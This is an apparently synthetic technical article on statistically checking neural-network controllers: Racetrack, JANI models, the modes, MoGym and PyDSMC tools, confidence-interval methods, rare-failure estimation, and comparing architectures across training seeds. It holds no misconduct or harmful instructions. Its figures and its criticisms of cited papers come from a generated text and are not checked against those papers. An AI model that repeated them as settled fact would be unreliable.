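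A stalled run stays in ‡ forever, so it never reaches the goal or crashes. Like parking, stalling therefore lowers the success estimate but can make the crash estimate look better. The engineer can measure stalling as the probability of eventually reaching ‡. It does not occur in Racetrack, where all nine accelerations are available until the run ends. If the finished product will contain software that replaces impossible actions, the engineer should include that software in the check, because it is part of the controller.

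To produce one run, the checker passes the current state to the network, receives an action, draws the next state at random from the model, and repeats until the run satisfies or violates the requirement. Gros and colleagues measured 1 to 4 milliseconds per call to the network. At that speed, the calls take less than a tenth of a second for a 20-step run but 10 to 40 seconds for a run in which the vehicle stays parked until the 10,000-step limit, and a lower limit saves most of that time.

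Many older statistical model checkers also accept an MDP, but they pick among the available actions at random. On Racetrack, random driving gives a success probability below 0.1 almost everywhere, which doesn't measure how well a trained controller drives. Random choices can also remain in a DSMC check. If the model contains a second vehicle with unspecified moves, the checker picks them with equal probability and, according to Klauck, warns the user. The estimate then applies to a second vehicle that drives at random, and could be far too optimistic for a hostile or careless one.

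### What the network reads

The construction assumes that the network takes the model's state directly as input. This is nearly true of Racetrack, where four of the network's 15 inputs are the position and velocity. The other 11 are the wall distances and the distance to the goal (horizontal, vertical and the sum of the two), which can all be computed from the position and the map. In general, a function f turns a state s into the network's inputs, and the controller chooses π(f(s)).

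With partial observation, f omits part of the state. For example, a car may sense only its surroundings. The Markov chain still exists, because the state still determines the network's input. But a network without memory must choose the same action in any two states that give it the same input. A low success probability may then come from missing inputs, in which case changing the network's width or depth would not fix it.

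Images are harder to handle because the function f would have to produce a picture from a handful of numbers, and one state of the model corresponds to many possible pictures, with different light, weather or dirt on the lens. The engineer would have to decide how often each occurs, and the estimated probability would depend on those decisions. Gros and colleagues left this case to future work. Klauck points to research in which a separate network first reduces the camera image to a list of relevant objects. The controller then reads the list, much as it reads a state in DSMC. A check of the controller alone would miss any mistakes in that list, so the engineer would need to add them to the model as random errors.

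### A formal model: JANI, modes and MoGym

JANI is a file format for formal models. A JANI file contains variables, one or more automata and the requirements to check. An automaton is a set of locations with edges between them. Each edge has a condition that must hold before it can be taken, and one or more destinations, each with a probability and a list of changes to the variables. The Racetrack file has two automata, the vehicle and the collision check. The vehicle automaton has an edge for each of the nine accelerations. It sends each move to the collision check, which returns "valid", "crash" or "goal".

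Klauck calls the format human-readable but not necessarily human-writable. Engineers can write the model in a more compact language and convert it. A common format lets them use the same file in several tools. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools* (2022) lists the Modest Toolset, Storm and Momba among these tools.

Gros and colleagues extended modes, the statistical model checker in the Modest Toolset, for DSMC. The extended checker rebuilds the trained network from a file of its weights. Klauck reports that a later version accepts any layer sizes and activation functions, which is convenient for comparing architectures. In principle it also accepts convolutional networks, though she had not tried them. Users can also connect any other program that takes a state and returns an action.

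MoGym adds training. It makes a JANI model available through the interface that reinforcement learning programs expect, so an engineer can train and check a network on the same model. It builds on Momba, a Python library for JANI models that is unrelated to *Momba*, the 2026 extension of SimBa to tasks with several objectives. The user has to specify:

- which automaton the network controls
- which requirement to train for, in the form "avoid this until that"
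- which variables the network sees (by default only the global ones)
- whether outputs refer to actions by number or by name
- the rewards

Momba's documentation lists default rewards of 100 for the goal, −100 for a dead end, −100 for an unavailable action and 0 for any other step. Training and checking must use the same settings for variables and actions, or the network will receive the wrong inputs or its outputs will be misread.

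The main benefit of this route is that mcsta, the probabilistic model checker in the same toolset, can compute the best value any controller can achieve, because the file contains every transition probability. On the small track above, that value is 0.9536, so the careful controller is optimal. If a candidate scores 0.80 there, about 0.15 of the shortfall comes from its decisions and the other 0.05 from the slippery road. An engineer who set a target of 0.99 would learn that no architecture can meet it, and could stop training larger networks.

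However, the computed optimum is a suitable benchmark only if the network's inputs give it enough information to reach that optimum. The optimum assumes a controller that sees the whole state, so a network with partial observation may be unable to reach it. With a deadline, the best choice can also depend on how many steps remain, as Gros and colleagues note for step-bounded requirements in general. The Racetrack network doesn't receive a step count, so it might fall short of the optimum for that reason alone.

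This route also requires more preparation. Someone has to write the formal model, and if the network learned in a separate simulator, the model must match that simulator in every detail. Software can also be an obstacle. According to Momba's documentation, written while the MoGym paper was under review in 2022, the Modest Toolset is not open source and its official version did not yet include the extension for networks. The project page for *Deep Statistical Model Checking* offers the original program, training scripts, trained weights and log files.

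### An ordinary simulator: PyDSMC

Most reinforcement learning tasks exist only as simulation code. Simulated robots and Atari games, for example, usually have no formal model. Many of these tasks share the Gymnasium interface, which has two main functions. "reset" starts a new episode, and "step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, two flags that show whether the episode has ended or run out of time, and any extra information the task provides. PyDSMC needs only this interface, so it can check a network on any task that uses it.

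The user states the requirement as a short function that takes a recorded run and returns a number, which is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no requirement. PyDSMC has ready-made functions for the return, the episode length and the probability of reaching the goal. In the example on the package page, Gros and colleagues identify a crash by a last reward of exactly −100. This check is convenient, but it fails if the user later rescales the rewards to help training. The function will then miss every crash, and the estimated crash probability will be 0 even if the controller does crash. Reading the crash from the task's extra information is safer, if that includes it.

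The user also sets the error bound ε, whether it is absolute or relative, and the significance level κ. In the paper, κ is the probability that the interval misses the true mean, so its usual value is 0.05. The comment beside κ on the package page instead describes it as the probability that the true mean lies within the interval. A user who followed that comment and entered 0.95 would get an interval with only a 5% probability of containing the true mean.

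Two further declarations state whether the quantity is yes-or-no and the smallest and largest values it can take. PyDSMC uses them to choose a statistical method. The limits matter because, without them, a very rare run could have a value so enormous that it changes the average, and no finite number of runs can rule that out. PyDSMC therefore has no method with guaranteed coverage for unbounded quantities.

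A probability always lies between 0 and 1, but the user has to work out the limits of a return. If every reward lies between 0 and r, and the discount factor γ is below 1, the return lies between 0 and r/(1 − γ). With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the upper limit is 100. In Racetrack, only the last step earns a reward, so the return lies between −50 and 100.

The limits on the return are easy to get wrong, and the PyDSMC paper seems to contain such a mistake. For a driving task based on Racetrack, it gives limits of −100 and 150 for the undiscounted return. But the rewards for intermediate targets add up to 100 and the goal earns another 150, so a perfect run is worth 250. The measured mean was 208.79, which is above the stated maximum. If the tool used the stated limits, the guarantee for that result does not hold. If limits are too wide, the guarantee still holds, but the check may need more runs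 than necessary. For example, the paper gives a lower limit of −999 for a car that has to climb a hill, although the largest possible penalty is 0.1 per step over 999 steps, or −99.9 in total.

The example on the package page also turns off random exploration during the check. That setting is right for a finished controller that will always take its preferred action, but not for one that will keep choosing at random.

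| | Formal model (JANI with modes or MoGym) | Simulator (PyDSMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Those that someone has written as a formal model | Any task with the Gymnasium interface |
| What the user declares | The formula, the automaton under control, the visible variables, the meaning of each output, ε and κ | A function that scores a run, whether the result is yes-or-no, its limits, ε and κ, or a limit on time or episodes |
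| What the tool records | An estimate for each requirement in the file; on request, the runs themselves for a visualisation program | An estimate and its settings for each requirement, the number of episodes and the running time; on request, every single result |
| Best achievable value | mcsta computes it if the state space fits in memory or on disk | Not available |

Without knowing the best achievable value, an engineer whose candidates all score 0.80 cannot tell whether the networks or the task limits the score. A simple hand-written controller is a partial substitute, because whatever it scores is achievable. Gros and colleagues wrote one for Racetrack that brakes near walls and otherwise accelerates towards the goal, and its success probability was moderately lower than that of their best networks. If such a controller scores higher than every candidate, the problem must be in the networks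 or their training, but if it scores lower, the engineer still does not know how much room for improvement is left.

Some tasks are available both as a simulator and as a formal model. For Racetrack, PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a simulation with the Gymnasium interface. An engineer can run the same trained network in the simulator and in the formal model, with the same map, slip probability and starting cell. If the two estimates differ by more than their statistical errors allow, the simulator and the model probably differ somewhere, and the engineer should find that difference before comparing architectures.

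## How many simulation runs a claim needs

A check of one trained network produces one result per run, which is 1 or 0 for a yes-or-no requirement. The estimate is the mean of the results after n runs:

X̄ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n

The true value is the mean that an endless series of runs would approach. The mean of a finite series almost never matches it exactly, so the checker reports a confidence interval around its estimate. The error bound ε is half the interval's width, and the significance level κ is the tolerated chance that the interval misses the true value. With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, an estimated crash probability of 0.04 gives an interval from 0.03 to 0.05. About one in 20 such intervals may miss the true value, and the output doesn't show which ones.

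Coverage is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if someone repeated the whole check endlessly. A method is sound if its coverage is at least 1 − κ for every distribution it applies to. Several popular methods reach 1 − κ only on average over all possible probabilities, so their coverage can be lower for the probability that an engineer's network actually has.

The user can fix n in advance and accept whatever ε results, or fix ε and have the checker run until it reaches that value. Either way, the runs must be independent and come from the same distribution, which is easy to violate by accident. Eight parallel copies of a simulator with the same seed can produce the same run eight times, so Gros and colleagues give each copy in PyDSMC its own seed. A check that stops at a time limit and discards unfinished runs will include too many short runs, which can inflate the estimated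 crash rate because runs that end in a crash tend to be short.

### Normal and Student's t intervals

The textbook interval is

X̄ ± z·s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the results and z is 1.96 for κ = 0.05. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. Student's t interval replaces z with a slightly larger number that depends on n. It is 2.26 for 10 runs and 1.96 for 1,000, so the two intervals differ only in small samples.

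For a yes-or-no requirement with true probability p, the standard deviation of the run results is about √(p(1 − p)). At 95% confidence, an error bound of 0.01 takes 9,604 runs if p is 0.5 and 1,825 if p is 0.05.

A confidence interval computed from the sample standard deviation is unreliable when crashes are rare. Suppose a network crashes in 1% of runs and the engineer simulates 50. The probability that no run crashes is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In that case the sample standard deviation is 0, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0, which excludes the true crash rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate at most about 39% of the time.

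Quantities with rare extreme values cause the same problem. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) tested the normal interval on a small Markov chain in which a rare, very large reward dominates the mean. With 500 runs, its coverage was about 39% instead of 95%. They then tested it on 44 requirements for standard verification models, repeating each test 5,000 times with 1,000 runs per test. Coverage averaged 94.6% and fell to 90.8% in the worst case. Many engineers would accept this mild shortfall for rough comparisons of return, but it can be far worse for rare crashes, as the 50-run example shows.

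### Exact intervals for yes-or-no requirements

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly and needs no approximation. After f failures in n runs, its upper limit is the failure probability at which f or fewer failures would have probability κ/2. Its lower limit is the one at which f or more would have probability κ/2. In terms of the beta distribution, with B(q; a, b) for its q-quantile, the interval runs

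from B(κ/2; f, n − f + 1) to B(1 − κ/2; f + 1, n − f)

with 0 as the lower limit if f = 0 and 1 as the upper limit if f = n. It is sound for every true probability. To guarantee ε = 0.01 at κ = 0.05 whatever the probability turns out to be, it needs 9,701 runs.

If none of n runs fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − (κ/2)^(1/n). For 1,000 runs and κ = 0.05, this limit is 0.37%, whereas the normal-approximation interval would give 0.

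### Hoeffding's inequality

Many model checkers use a simpler formula. For results that always lie between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sound interval X̄ ± ε if

n ≥ (b − a)²·ln(2/κ)/(2ε²)

For probabilities, b − a is 1, and the formula is also called the Okamoto bound. With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, it gives ln(40)/0.0002 = 18,444.4, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. On Racetrack, at 20 network calls per run and 4 milliseconds per call, the calls would take about 25 minutes.

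Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, but higher confidence requires relatively few more. Lowering κ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number only to 38,005. An engineer who checks four requirements on the same runs, and wants all four intervals to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, can use κ = 0.0125 for each, which requires 25,376 runs in total. Comparing many candidates calls for a similar correction.

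The formula doesn't account for how much the results vary, so it requires more runs than necessary. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, give the example of a possibly loaded die that never lands on one in five throws. With κ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.55 on the probability of a one, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.45. Budde and colleagues advise against using the Okamoto bound to estimate probabilities, since Clopper-Pearson gives the same guarantee with about half as many runs.

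### Intervals for returns and other amounts

Clopper-Pearson does not apply to returns, and Hoeffding's interval grows in proportion to the range b − a. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) does better when few results lie near the limits. It concerns the whole distribution: with probability at least 1 − κ, the share of results below any value x differs from the true probability by at most

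η = √(ln(2/κ)/(2n))

at all x simultaneously. An interval for the mean follows in two steps. For the lower limit, take the highest share η of the results and replace each with a. For the upper limit, take the lowest share η and replace each with b. The result always lies within Hoeffding's interval and can be half as wide. In Budde and colleagues' tests, with 500,000 runs each, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide.

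DKW covers the whole distribution, so it can also be used to assess bad runs that a mean hides. With 10,000 runs, η is 0.0136, so the 95th percentile of the time to the goal lies between the 93.6th and 96.4th percentiles of the sample. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) use the inequality this way for quantiles and for conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. They have added both to the modes model checker.

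If a quantity is never negative but has no upper limit, simulation runs can still give a sound lower bound on its mean, because a missed extreme run could only have raised the mean. The engineer replaces the highest fraction η of the sampled values with 0 and averages the results. This gives a sound lower bound on mean arrival time, though a designer usually wants an upper bound.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

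The Chow-Robbins method computes a normal confidence interval after every run and stops once its half-width falls to ε. Its coverage approaches 1 − κ as ε approaches 0, but for any fixed ε it can be much lower. In the tests on 44 requirements, its worst coverage was 72.3%.

A checker that stops at the first narrow confidence interval tends to stop when its estimate is wrong, because the interval's width and the estimate depend on the same runs. A chance streak of runs without failures makes the estimated failure probability too low and the interval too narrow at the same time. Using a sound interval such as Clopper-Pearson does not prevent this, because its coverage guarantee requires the number of runs to be chosen beforehand.

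One sound alternative is to compute n in advance for the worst case, p = 0.5, which gives the 9,701 runs above. Another is to work in two stages. Suppose 1,000 pilot runs contain 50 crashes. Clopper-Pearson with κ = 0.01 then puts the crash probability below 0.08. With 0.08 as the new worst case and the remaining κ = 0.04, the checker needs roughly 3,200 fresh runs, for a total of about 4,200.

A checker that really wants to look after every run needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − κ. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert (2008), in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, build one from the empirical Bernstein bound. For a single n, with R = b − a, the bound is

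|X̄ − μ| ≤ s·√(2·ln(3/κ)/n) + 3R·ln(3/κ)/n

where μ is the true mean. The range R appears only in the second term, which shrinks quickly, so the method benefits when results vary little. To make the bound hold at every n, their EBStop algorithm replaces κ with a sequence of ever smaller values d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, whose sum is at most κ.

EBStop estimates μ to within a relative error ε, such as 5%. It keeps the best lower bound L and the best upper bound U on |μ| found so far, and stops when (1 + ε)L ≥ (1 − ε)U. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of runs grows with the larger of σ²/(ε²μ²) and R/(ε|μ|), where σ is the true standard deviation. A mean near 0 therefore requires many runs, and with a mean of exactly 0 the algorithm may never stop. This makes a relative error unsuitable for estimating the crash probability of a network that never crashes.

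### Testing a threshold

Often the engineer only needs to know whether the failure probability is acceptable. An interval answers this if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Wald's sequential probability ratio test usually answers sooner. The user names an acceptable failure probability p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. After f failures in n runs the test computes how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀:

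Λ = (p₁/p₀)^f · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − f)

After each simulation run, the sequential probability ratio test computes Λ, the likelihood of the results so far if the network fails with probability p₁, divided by their likelihood if it fails with a lower probability p₀. The test rejects the network if Λ ≥ (1 − β)/α, accepts it if Λ ≤ β/(1 − α), and otherwise simulates another run. Here α is the target probability of rejecting a network that fails with probability p₀, and β is the target probability of accepting one that fails with probability p₁. With these thresholds, the two actual error probabilities add up to at most α + β.

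With p₀ = 0.005, p₁ = 0.015 and α = β = 0.05, the test accepts a network after 292 runs without a failure, and each failure delays acceptance by about 110 runs. Three failures within the first 37 runs lead to rejection. For a network that fails with probability 0.005, the test needs about 600 runs on average, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 1,050. Budde and colleagues consider the test sound if either verdict is acceptable when the failure probability lies between p₀ and p₁.

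Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a test without such a grey zone. It simulates runs in batches, compares the success rate so far with the threshold, and stops when the chance of a wrong verdict, calculated with a Clopper-Pearson formula, falls below the chosen level. They applied it to three neural controllers and repeated every check 100 times.

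| System | Controller network | Requirement on a run | Average runs per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | Layers of 25 and 15 neurons | Reach the hilltop within 4, 7 or 10 seconds | 2.2 to 160 |
| Two-legged robot | Two layers of 400 neurons, six outputs | Walk past a set distance in 5 seconds without falling, tilting or drifting sideways | 6.5 to 160 |
| Magnetic levitation | Seven hidden layers of 5 neurons | Keep the accumulated position error below a limit for 5 seconds | 2.5 to 330 |

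Exact verification tools of the time could not handle the robot's layers of 400 neurons, but the statistical check took less than a second. It needed few runs because most true probabilities were far from the threshold. For example, a controller that succeeds with probability at least 0.9 has at most a 1% chance of failing its first two runs, so the check can stop after two such failures.

Zarei and colleagues state that the verdict is right with at least the chosen confidence whenever the true probability differs from the threshold. This guarantee is hard to accept because their method repeats the test after every batch, the practice that makes sequential Clopper-Pearson unsound. With a threshold of 0.5, a tolerated error of 5% and batches of one run, five successes in a row end the check with one verdict, and five failures in a row end it with the other. If the true probability is 0.5001,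 the two verdicts are almost equally likely, so the error is close to one half. There is unavoidably some range around the threshold in which the guarantee does not hold.

The experiments do not settle whether the verdicts are correct as often as the nominal 95%. In the worst case, 92 of the 100 repeats agreed, and a shortfall that small could easily be chance. The majority verdict also served as the correct answer, so a wrong majority would have gone unnoticed.

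According to the stated formula, "true" in the tables of verdicts means that the success probability exceeds the threshold. For the car with 10 seconds, the table has "false" at thresholds 0.3 and 0.6 and "true" at 0.9, but a probability above 0.9 would also exceed 0.3 and 0.6. The entries make sense only if "true" means "below the threshold". The car's success probability would then be between 0.6 and 0.9, whereas the text gives it as above 0.9.

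### How PyDSMC chooses a method

PyDSMC picks one of these methods from the user's declarations, including whether the method has to be sound.

| Setting | Kind of result | Sound method | Standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | Yes-or-no | Clopper-Pearson | Normal interval |
| Fixed number of runs | Bounded amount | DKW | Student's t |
| Stop at absolute ε | Yes-or-no | Clopper-Pearson, n computed in advance | Chow-Robbins |
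| Stop at absolute ε | Bounded amount | Hoeffding, n computed in advance | Sequential Student's t |
| Stop at relative ε | Yes-or-no | EBStop | Chow-Robbins |
| Stop at relative ε | Bounded amount | EBStop | Sequential Student's t |
| Either | Unbounded amount | None | Student's t, fixed or sequential |

The standard methods are the default, so a user who wants a guarantee has to select a sound method. In Budde and colleagues' survey of model checkers, only two of the ten tools that estimate probabilities to a given precision used a sound method by default, and both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary.

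Gros and colleagues found that Clopper-Pearson took about twice as many runs as normal intervals at PyDSMC's default settings. That increase is acceptable for a safety requirement, but the increase can be much larger for returns. In the driving task based on Racetrack, EBStop needed 23,000 episodes to estimate the undiscounted return to within 2.5%. Based on the reported standard deviation, a Student's t interval would have needed about 1,300.

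### Reading a table of results

The choice of interval method affects what a reader may conclude from Gros and colleagues' results for eight tasks. In Minigrid, the grid with moving obstacles, the estimated collision probability is 0.0, with a printed interval of 0.0 to 0.0. PyDSMC used a normal interval and recorded that the estimate had converged after 1,000 episodes. If an engineer had checked only this requirement, the program would have stopped there with a zero-width interval. A Clopper-Pearson interval at that point would have had an upper limit of 0.37%, or one collision in 270 episodes.

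The evidence against collisions is probably stronger than that. PyDSMC checked all requirements on the same episodes and continued until the slowest had converged, after 249,000 episodes. The widths of the other printed intervals are consistent with that number. If none of those episodes contained a collision, the Clopper-Pearson limit falls to about 0.0015%. A reader who sees only "0.0" and "1,000" cannot tell which limit applies, so a report should give the number of failures and the number of runs behind each interval.

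The problem is milder for Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Its estimated probability of a negative return is 0.9%, with a normal interval from 0.49% to 1.31%. These figures are consistent with 18 negative returns in 2,000 episodes, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.53% to 1.42%. The normal interval is symmetrical, so it understates how likely a rare failure might be.

Gros and colleagues fixed the number of episodes at 10,000 for the Atari game Breakout and computed a sound interval for the mean return, which lies between 0 and 864. The sample mean was 25.81, and the DKW interval runs from 24.84 to 37.54. The upper side is wide because the interval allows for a fraction η = 0.0136 of episodes that reach the maximum score but are missing from the sample, which would add 0.0136 × 864 = 11.7 points. Reducing that to one point would take about 1.4 million episodes. The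 10,000 episodes took over ten and a half hours, so the larger run would take about two months at the same speed.

A Student's t interval on the same data would extend about 0.3 points either side of the mean. This interval is far more useful if the agent never scores near 864, but we cannot prove that from the 10,000 episodes alone. It is often better to estimate the probability of meeting a yes-or-no requirement instead, such as "the agent scores at least 20 points". With a sound method, 10,000 episodes are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.01.

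Sound methods also depend on the limits the user declares on the return. The driving task's measured mean return exceeds its stated upper limit of 150, which may be only a misprint for 250. If EBStop did use 150, the correct limit would have restored its guarantee with probably only about a tenth more episodes. The hill-climbing car's overly wide limits made a bigger difference. EBStop took 31,000 episodes to estimate an undiscounted return that hardly varies, because the declared range was 1,099 points. With the true range of about 200, it would have needed roughly a fifth as many.

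### Rare failures

Safety requirements often set a very low limit on the failure probability. If the true probability is p, then n runs pass without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of 0.001 the formula gives 2,995 runs. The claim is one-sided, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would need 3,688. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 million, because it takes no account of how little a rare event varies. If the engineer decides beforehand to tolerate one or two failures, the number rises:

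| Claimed limit on the failure probability | Runs with no failure | Runs with at most one | Runs with at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The engineer has to choose the number of allowed failures before the first run. Suppose someone plans 2,995 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the check to 4,742 runs with one failure allowed. Under this procedure, a network that fails with probability 0.001 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

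A network also needs a failure probability well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, a network has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. At 0.0001, the chance is 74%. An engineer who expects candidates close to the limit should plan for more runs and allow some failures, so that fewer good networks are rejected by chance.

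To show that the failure probability is below one in a million, plain simulation needs three million runs without a failure. Importance splitting can reduce the work by breaking a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. The engineer defines levels that lead towards the failure. The checker starts many runs, saves the state of each one that reaches the first level, starts many new runs from those states, and repeats this at every level. It then estimates the failure probability by multiplying together the shares of runs that get from each level to the next.

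Suppose a Racetrack vehicle crashes only if eight braking attempts in a row slip, which has probability 0.2⁸ = 0.00000256. If the levels count the slips so far, a run moves from each level to the next with probability 0.2. With 1,000 partial runs per level, 8,000 in total, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 18%. Plain simulation would need about 12 million full runs for the same precision. In this ideal example, every vehicle at a given level is in the same situation. In practice, some saved states are much more dangerous than others, which makes the error larger.

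The method has three requirements. The simulator must be able to save and restore a complete state, including the memory of a recurrent network. Gymnasium's "reset" and "step" functions do not provide this, so whether it is possible depends on the task. The engineer also needs a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the distance to the wall compared with the braking distance. A poor measure discards the runs that would have failed and can produce an estimate that is far too low. Finally, the run must still involve randomness after the restart. If chance only determines the starting position, all copies of a saved state behave identically.

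With splitting, the estimate is a product of fractions from runs that share ancestors, so the Clopper-Pearson interval no longer applies. The usual remedy is to repeat the whole procedure independently and compute a normal or Student's t interval from the results, but that interval is not sound. Budde and colleagues leave extending their sound methods to rare events for future work. PyDSMC does not offer splitting, and modes offers it only for tasks with a formal model.

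## Comparing architectures across repeated training runs

Training six architectures with ten seeds each produces 60 networks. If an engineer checks all of them, the estimates will differ both because each check uses a limited number of random runs and because each seed produces a different network.

### Seeds and runs

In their Racetrack scaling study, Gros and colleagues found that the results barely changed when they checked the same network several times. But the number of runs per check varied more between the five networks for one map size than from one map size to the next.

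The two sources can be written separately. Let p be a network's true failure probability, τ² the variance of p across the seeds of one architecture, and σ² the average of p(1 − p), which measures the variation between runs. If an engineer trains S seeds and simulates n runs of each network, the estimate of the architecture's mean failure probability has variance

τ²/S + σ²/(S·n)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In the earlier example, one architecture's five networks crashed in 1%, 1%, 2%, 30% and 40% of runs. With 1,000 runs per network, the mean crash rate of 14.8% has a standard error of 8.4 percentage points, and a million runs per network would leave it at 8.4. Spreading the original 5,000 runs over 50 seeds would reduce the standard error to about 2.7 points but would require training 45 more networks.

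The best balance depends on what training costs. For a fixed total cost, the variance is lowest when

n = √((cost of one training run / cost of one simulation run) · σ²/τ²)

If training takes an hour and a simulated run takes 0.08 seconds, the formula gives about 350 runs per network in the example. Beyond that, training with another seed is a better use of the time. The formula applies to estimating the mean, and deciding whether each network meets a strict threshold takes many more runs.

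For a safety requirement, the pass rate (the probability that a new seed produces a network that meets the requirement) is often more useful than the mean. If ten out of ten networks pass, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that the pass rate is at least 74%, because an architecture with a pass rate of 0.74 would produce ten passes out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To claim a pass rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the engineer needs 59 passes out of 59. Even an architecture with a true pass rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of passing all 59.

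### The search step by step

1. Write down the decision, the requirement with its thresholds, and the total error probability κ for the whole search.
2. Give every architecture the same training budget. With equal numbers of simulated steps, a large network gets more computing time, and with equal computing time a small one gets more steps. Either rule is defensible, but a short budget favours whichever architecture learns fastest.
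3. Give every architecture the same number of tuning trials, on seeds that stay out of the comparison. Settings tuned on the comparison seeds would suit those seeds unusually well.
4. Train the same number of seeds per architecture and keep all of them. If training collapses with one seed, count it as a network that fails the requirement.
5. Save each network at regular intervals during training, and use separate runs to choose which saved version enters the comparison.
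6. Screen all the networks with few runs, drop those that are clearly worse than the leader, and spend the saved runs on the rest.
7. Re-test the winner on fresh runs. If the decision concerns an architecture, train fresh seeds of it too.

### Why a training curve can pick the wrong network

In the PyDSMC study, Gros and colleagues tested the practice of skipping step 5 and keeping the version with the highest return during training. They trained controllers with PPO on Racetrack and on a version of Minigrid. After every training step, they ran evaluation episodes without random exploration and kept these out of the training data. They then repeated the comparison with ten seeds on several tasks, including Half Cheetah trained with SAC.

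The training and evaluation curves mostly lay outside each other's 95% confidence intervals. In the experiments with ten seeds, this was true for both the best network and the average. Some papers also plot the highest and lowest training returns across seeds, but that range gave no useful information about how the networks performed.

The training and evaluation curves also peaked at different times. On Racetrack and Minigrid, choosing the network saved at the peak of the training curve gave substantially worse performance than choosing the one saved at the peak of the evaluation curve.

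The mismatch arises partly because, during training, the controller takes random exploratory actions that the finished controller will not take. Each point on the curve also averages recent episodes, which were collected while the network was changing. That average may cover too few episodes to be precise.

How well the training curve works depends on the task. Gros and colleagues looked for cases where it was good enough and found a few, which they call rare. They acknowledge that checking after every training step takes a lot of computation and may be impractical, so they recommend checking at regular intervals. Their comparison probably makes the evaluation curve look slightly better than it is, because its peak is the highest of many noisy estimates. Checking both saved versions again with new samples would be fairer.

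Saving ten versions of each of the 60 networks also raises the number of candidates to 600, and it's easy to leave the other 540 out when reporting the result. The simplest solution is to choose one version of each network using a small set of runs, discard those runs, and start the comparison with 60 candidates.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Successive elimination is a standard way to save runs without losing the guarantee. The engineer plans T rounds for K candidates. In each round, every surviving candidate gets more runs and a new confidence interval. A candidate drops out if its upper bound on the success probability lies below the leader's lower bound, or, when comparing crash probabilities, if its lower bound lies above the leader's upper bound.

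The guarantee requires all the intervals to contain their true values simultaneously with probability at least 1 − κ. Giving each interval an error probability of κ/(K·T) is enough. If all the intervals contain their true values, the best network cannot be eliminated, because elimination would require another network to have a higher true success probability.

With Hoeffding intervals, a candidate whose success probability is Δ below the leader's typically drops out after about

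n = 2·ln(2KT/κ)/Δ²

runs. For 60 networks, four rounds and κ = 0.05, a network 20 percentage points behind the leader needs about 460 runs, and one that is 2 points behind needs about 46,000. Most of the work therefore goes into separating networks that are nearly equal, where a wrong choice costs little. An engineer who doesn't care about differences below 2 points can stop there.

Networks of intermediate quality can also take many simulation runs to evaluate. Gros and colleagues found an "easy-hard-easy" pattern when they checked Racetrack networks at different stages of training. Barely trained networks nearly always crashed and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so both needed few runs. Outcomes varied most for the networks in between, which took longest to check.

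Smart sampling uses a fixed budget instead. It comes from lightweight SMC, which searches for a good strategy in an MDP without training. Lightweight SMC represents each strategy as a 32-bit number. In a state with k available actions, the program hashes this number together with the state and uses the remainder of the hash after division by k to pick an action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the program doesn't need to store the strategy as a table.

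Smart sampling draws many strategies at random and divides a budget of simulation runs equally among them. It keeps the half with the better estimates, divides the same budget among those, and repeats until one is left. Trained networks can replace the random strategies. With 60 networks and 30,000 runs per round, each network gets 500 runs in the first round, the remaining 30 get 1,000 each in the second, and the last two get 15,000 each in the final round. Choosing one network takes six rounds and 180,000 runs. The method may still eliminate the best network, because it compares the estimates without considering their confidence intervals.

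*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) compares six rules for dropping strategies on 40 benchmark problems, several based on Racetrack. The simplest rule compares only the estimates, and the most cautious one requires intervals that do not overlap. Of the 37 problems with a clear winner, the simplest rule was part of the best combination on 15 and the most cautious on 2. Trying thousands of strategies with about 30 runs each in the first round usually helped.

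This result probably does not apply to trained networks. A random strategy takes almost no time to create and is usually bad, so discarding a good one by mistake matters little when there are thousands more to try. With only 60 trained networks, each of which may have taken an hour to train, the cautious rule makes more sense, especially as simulation often takes less time than training.

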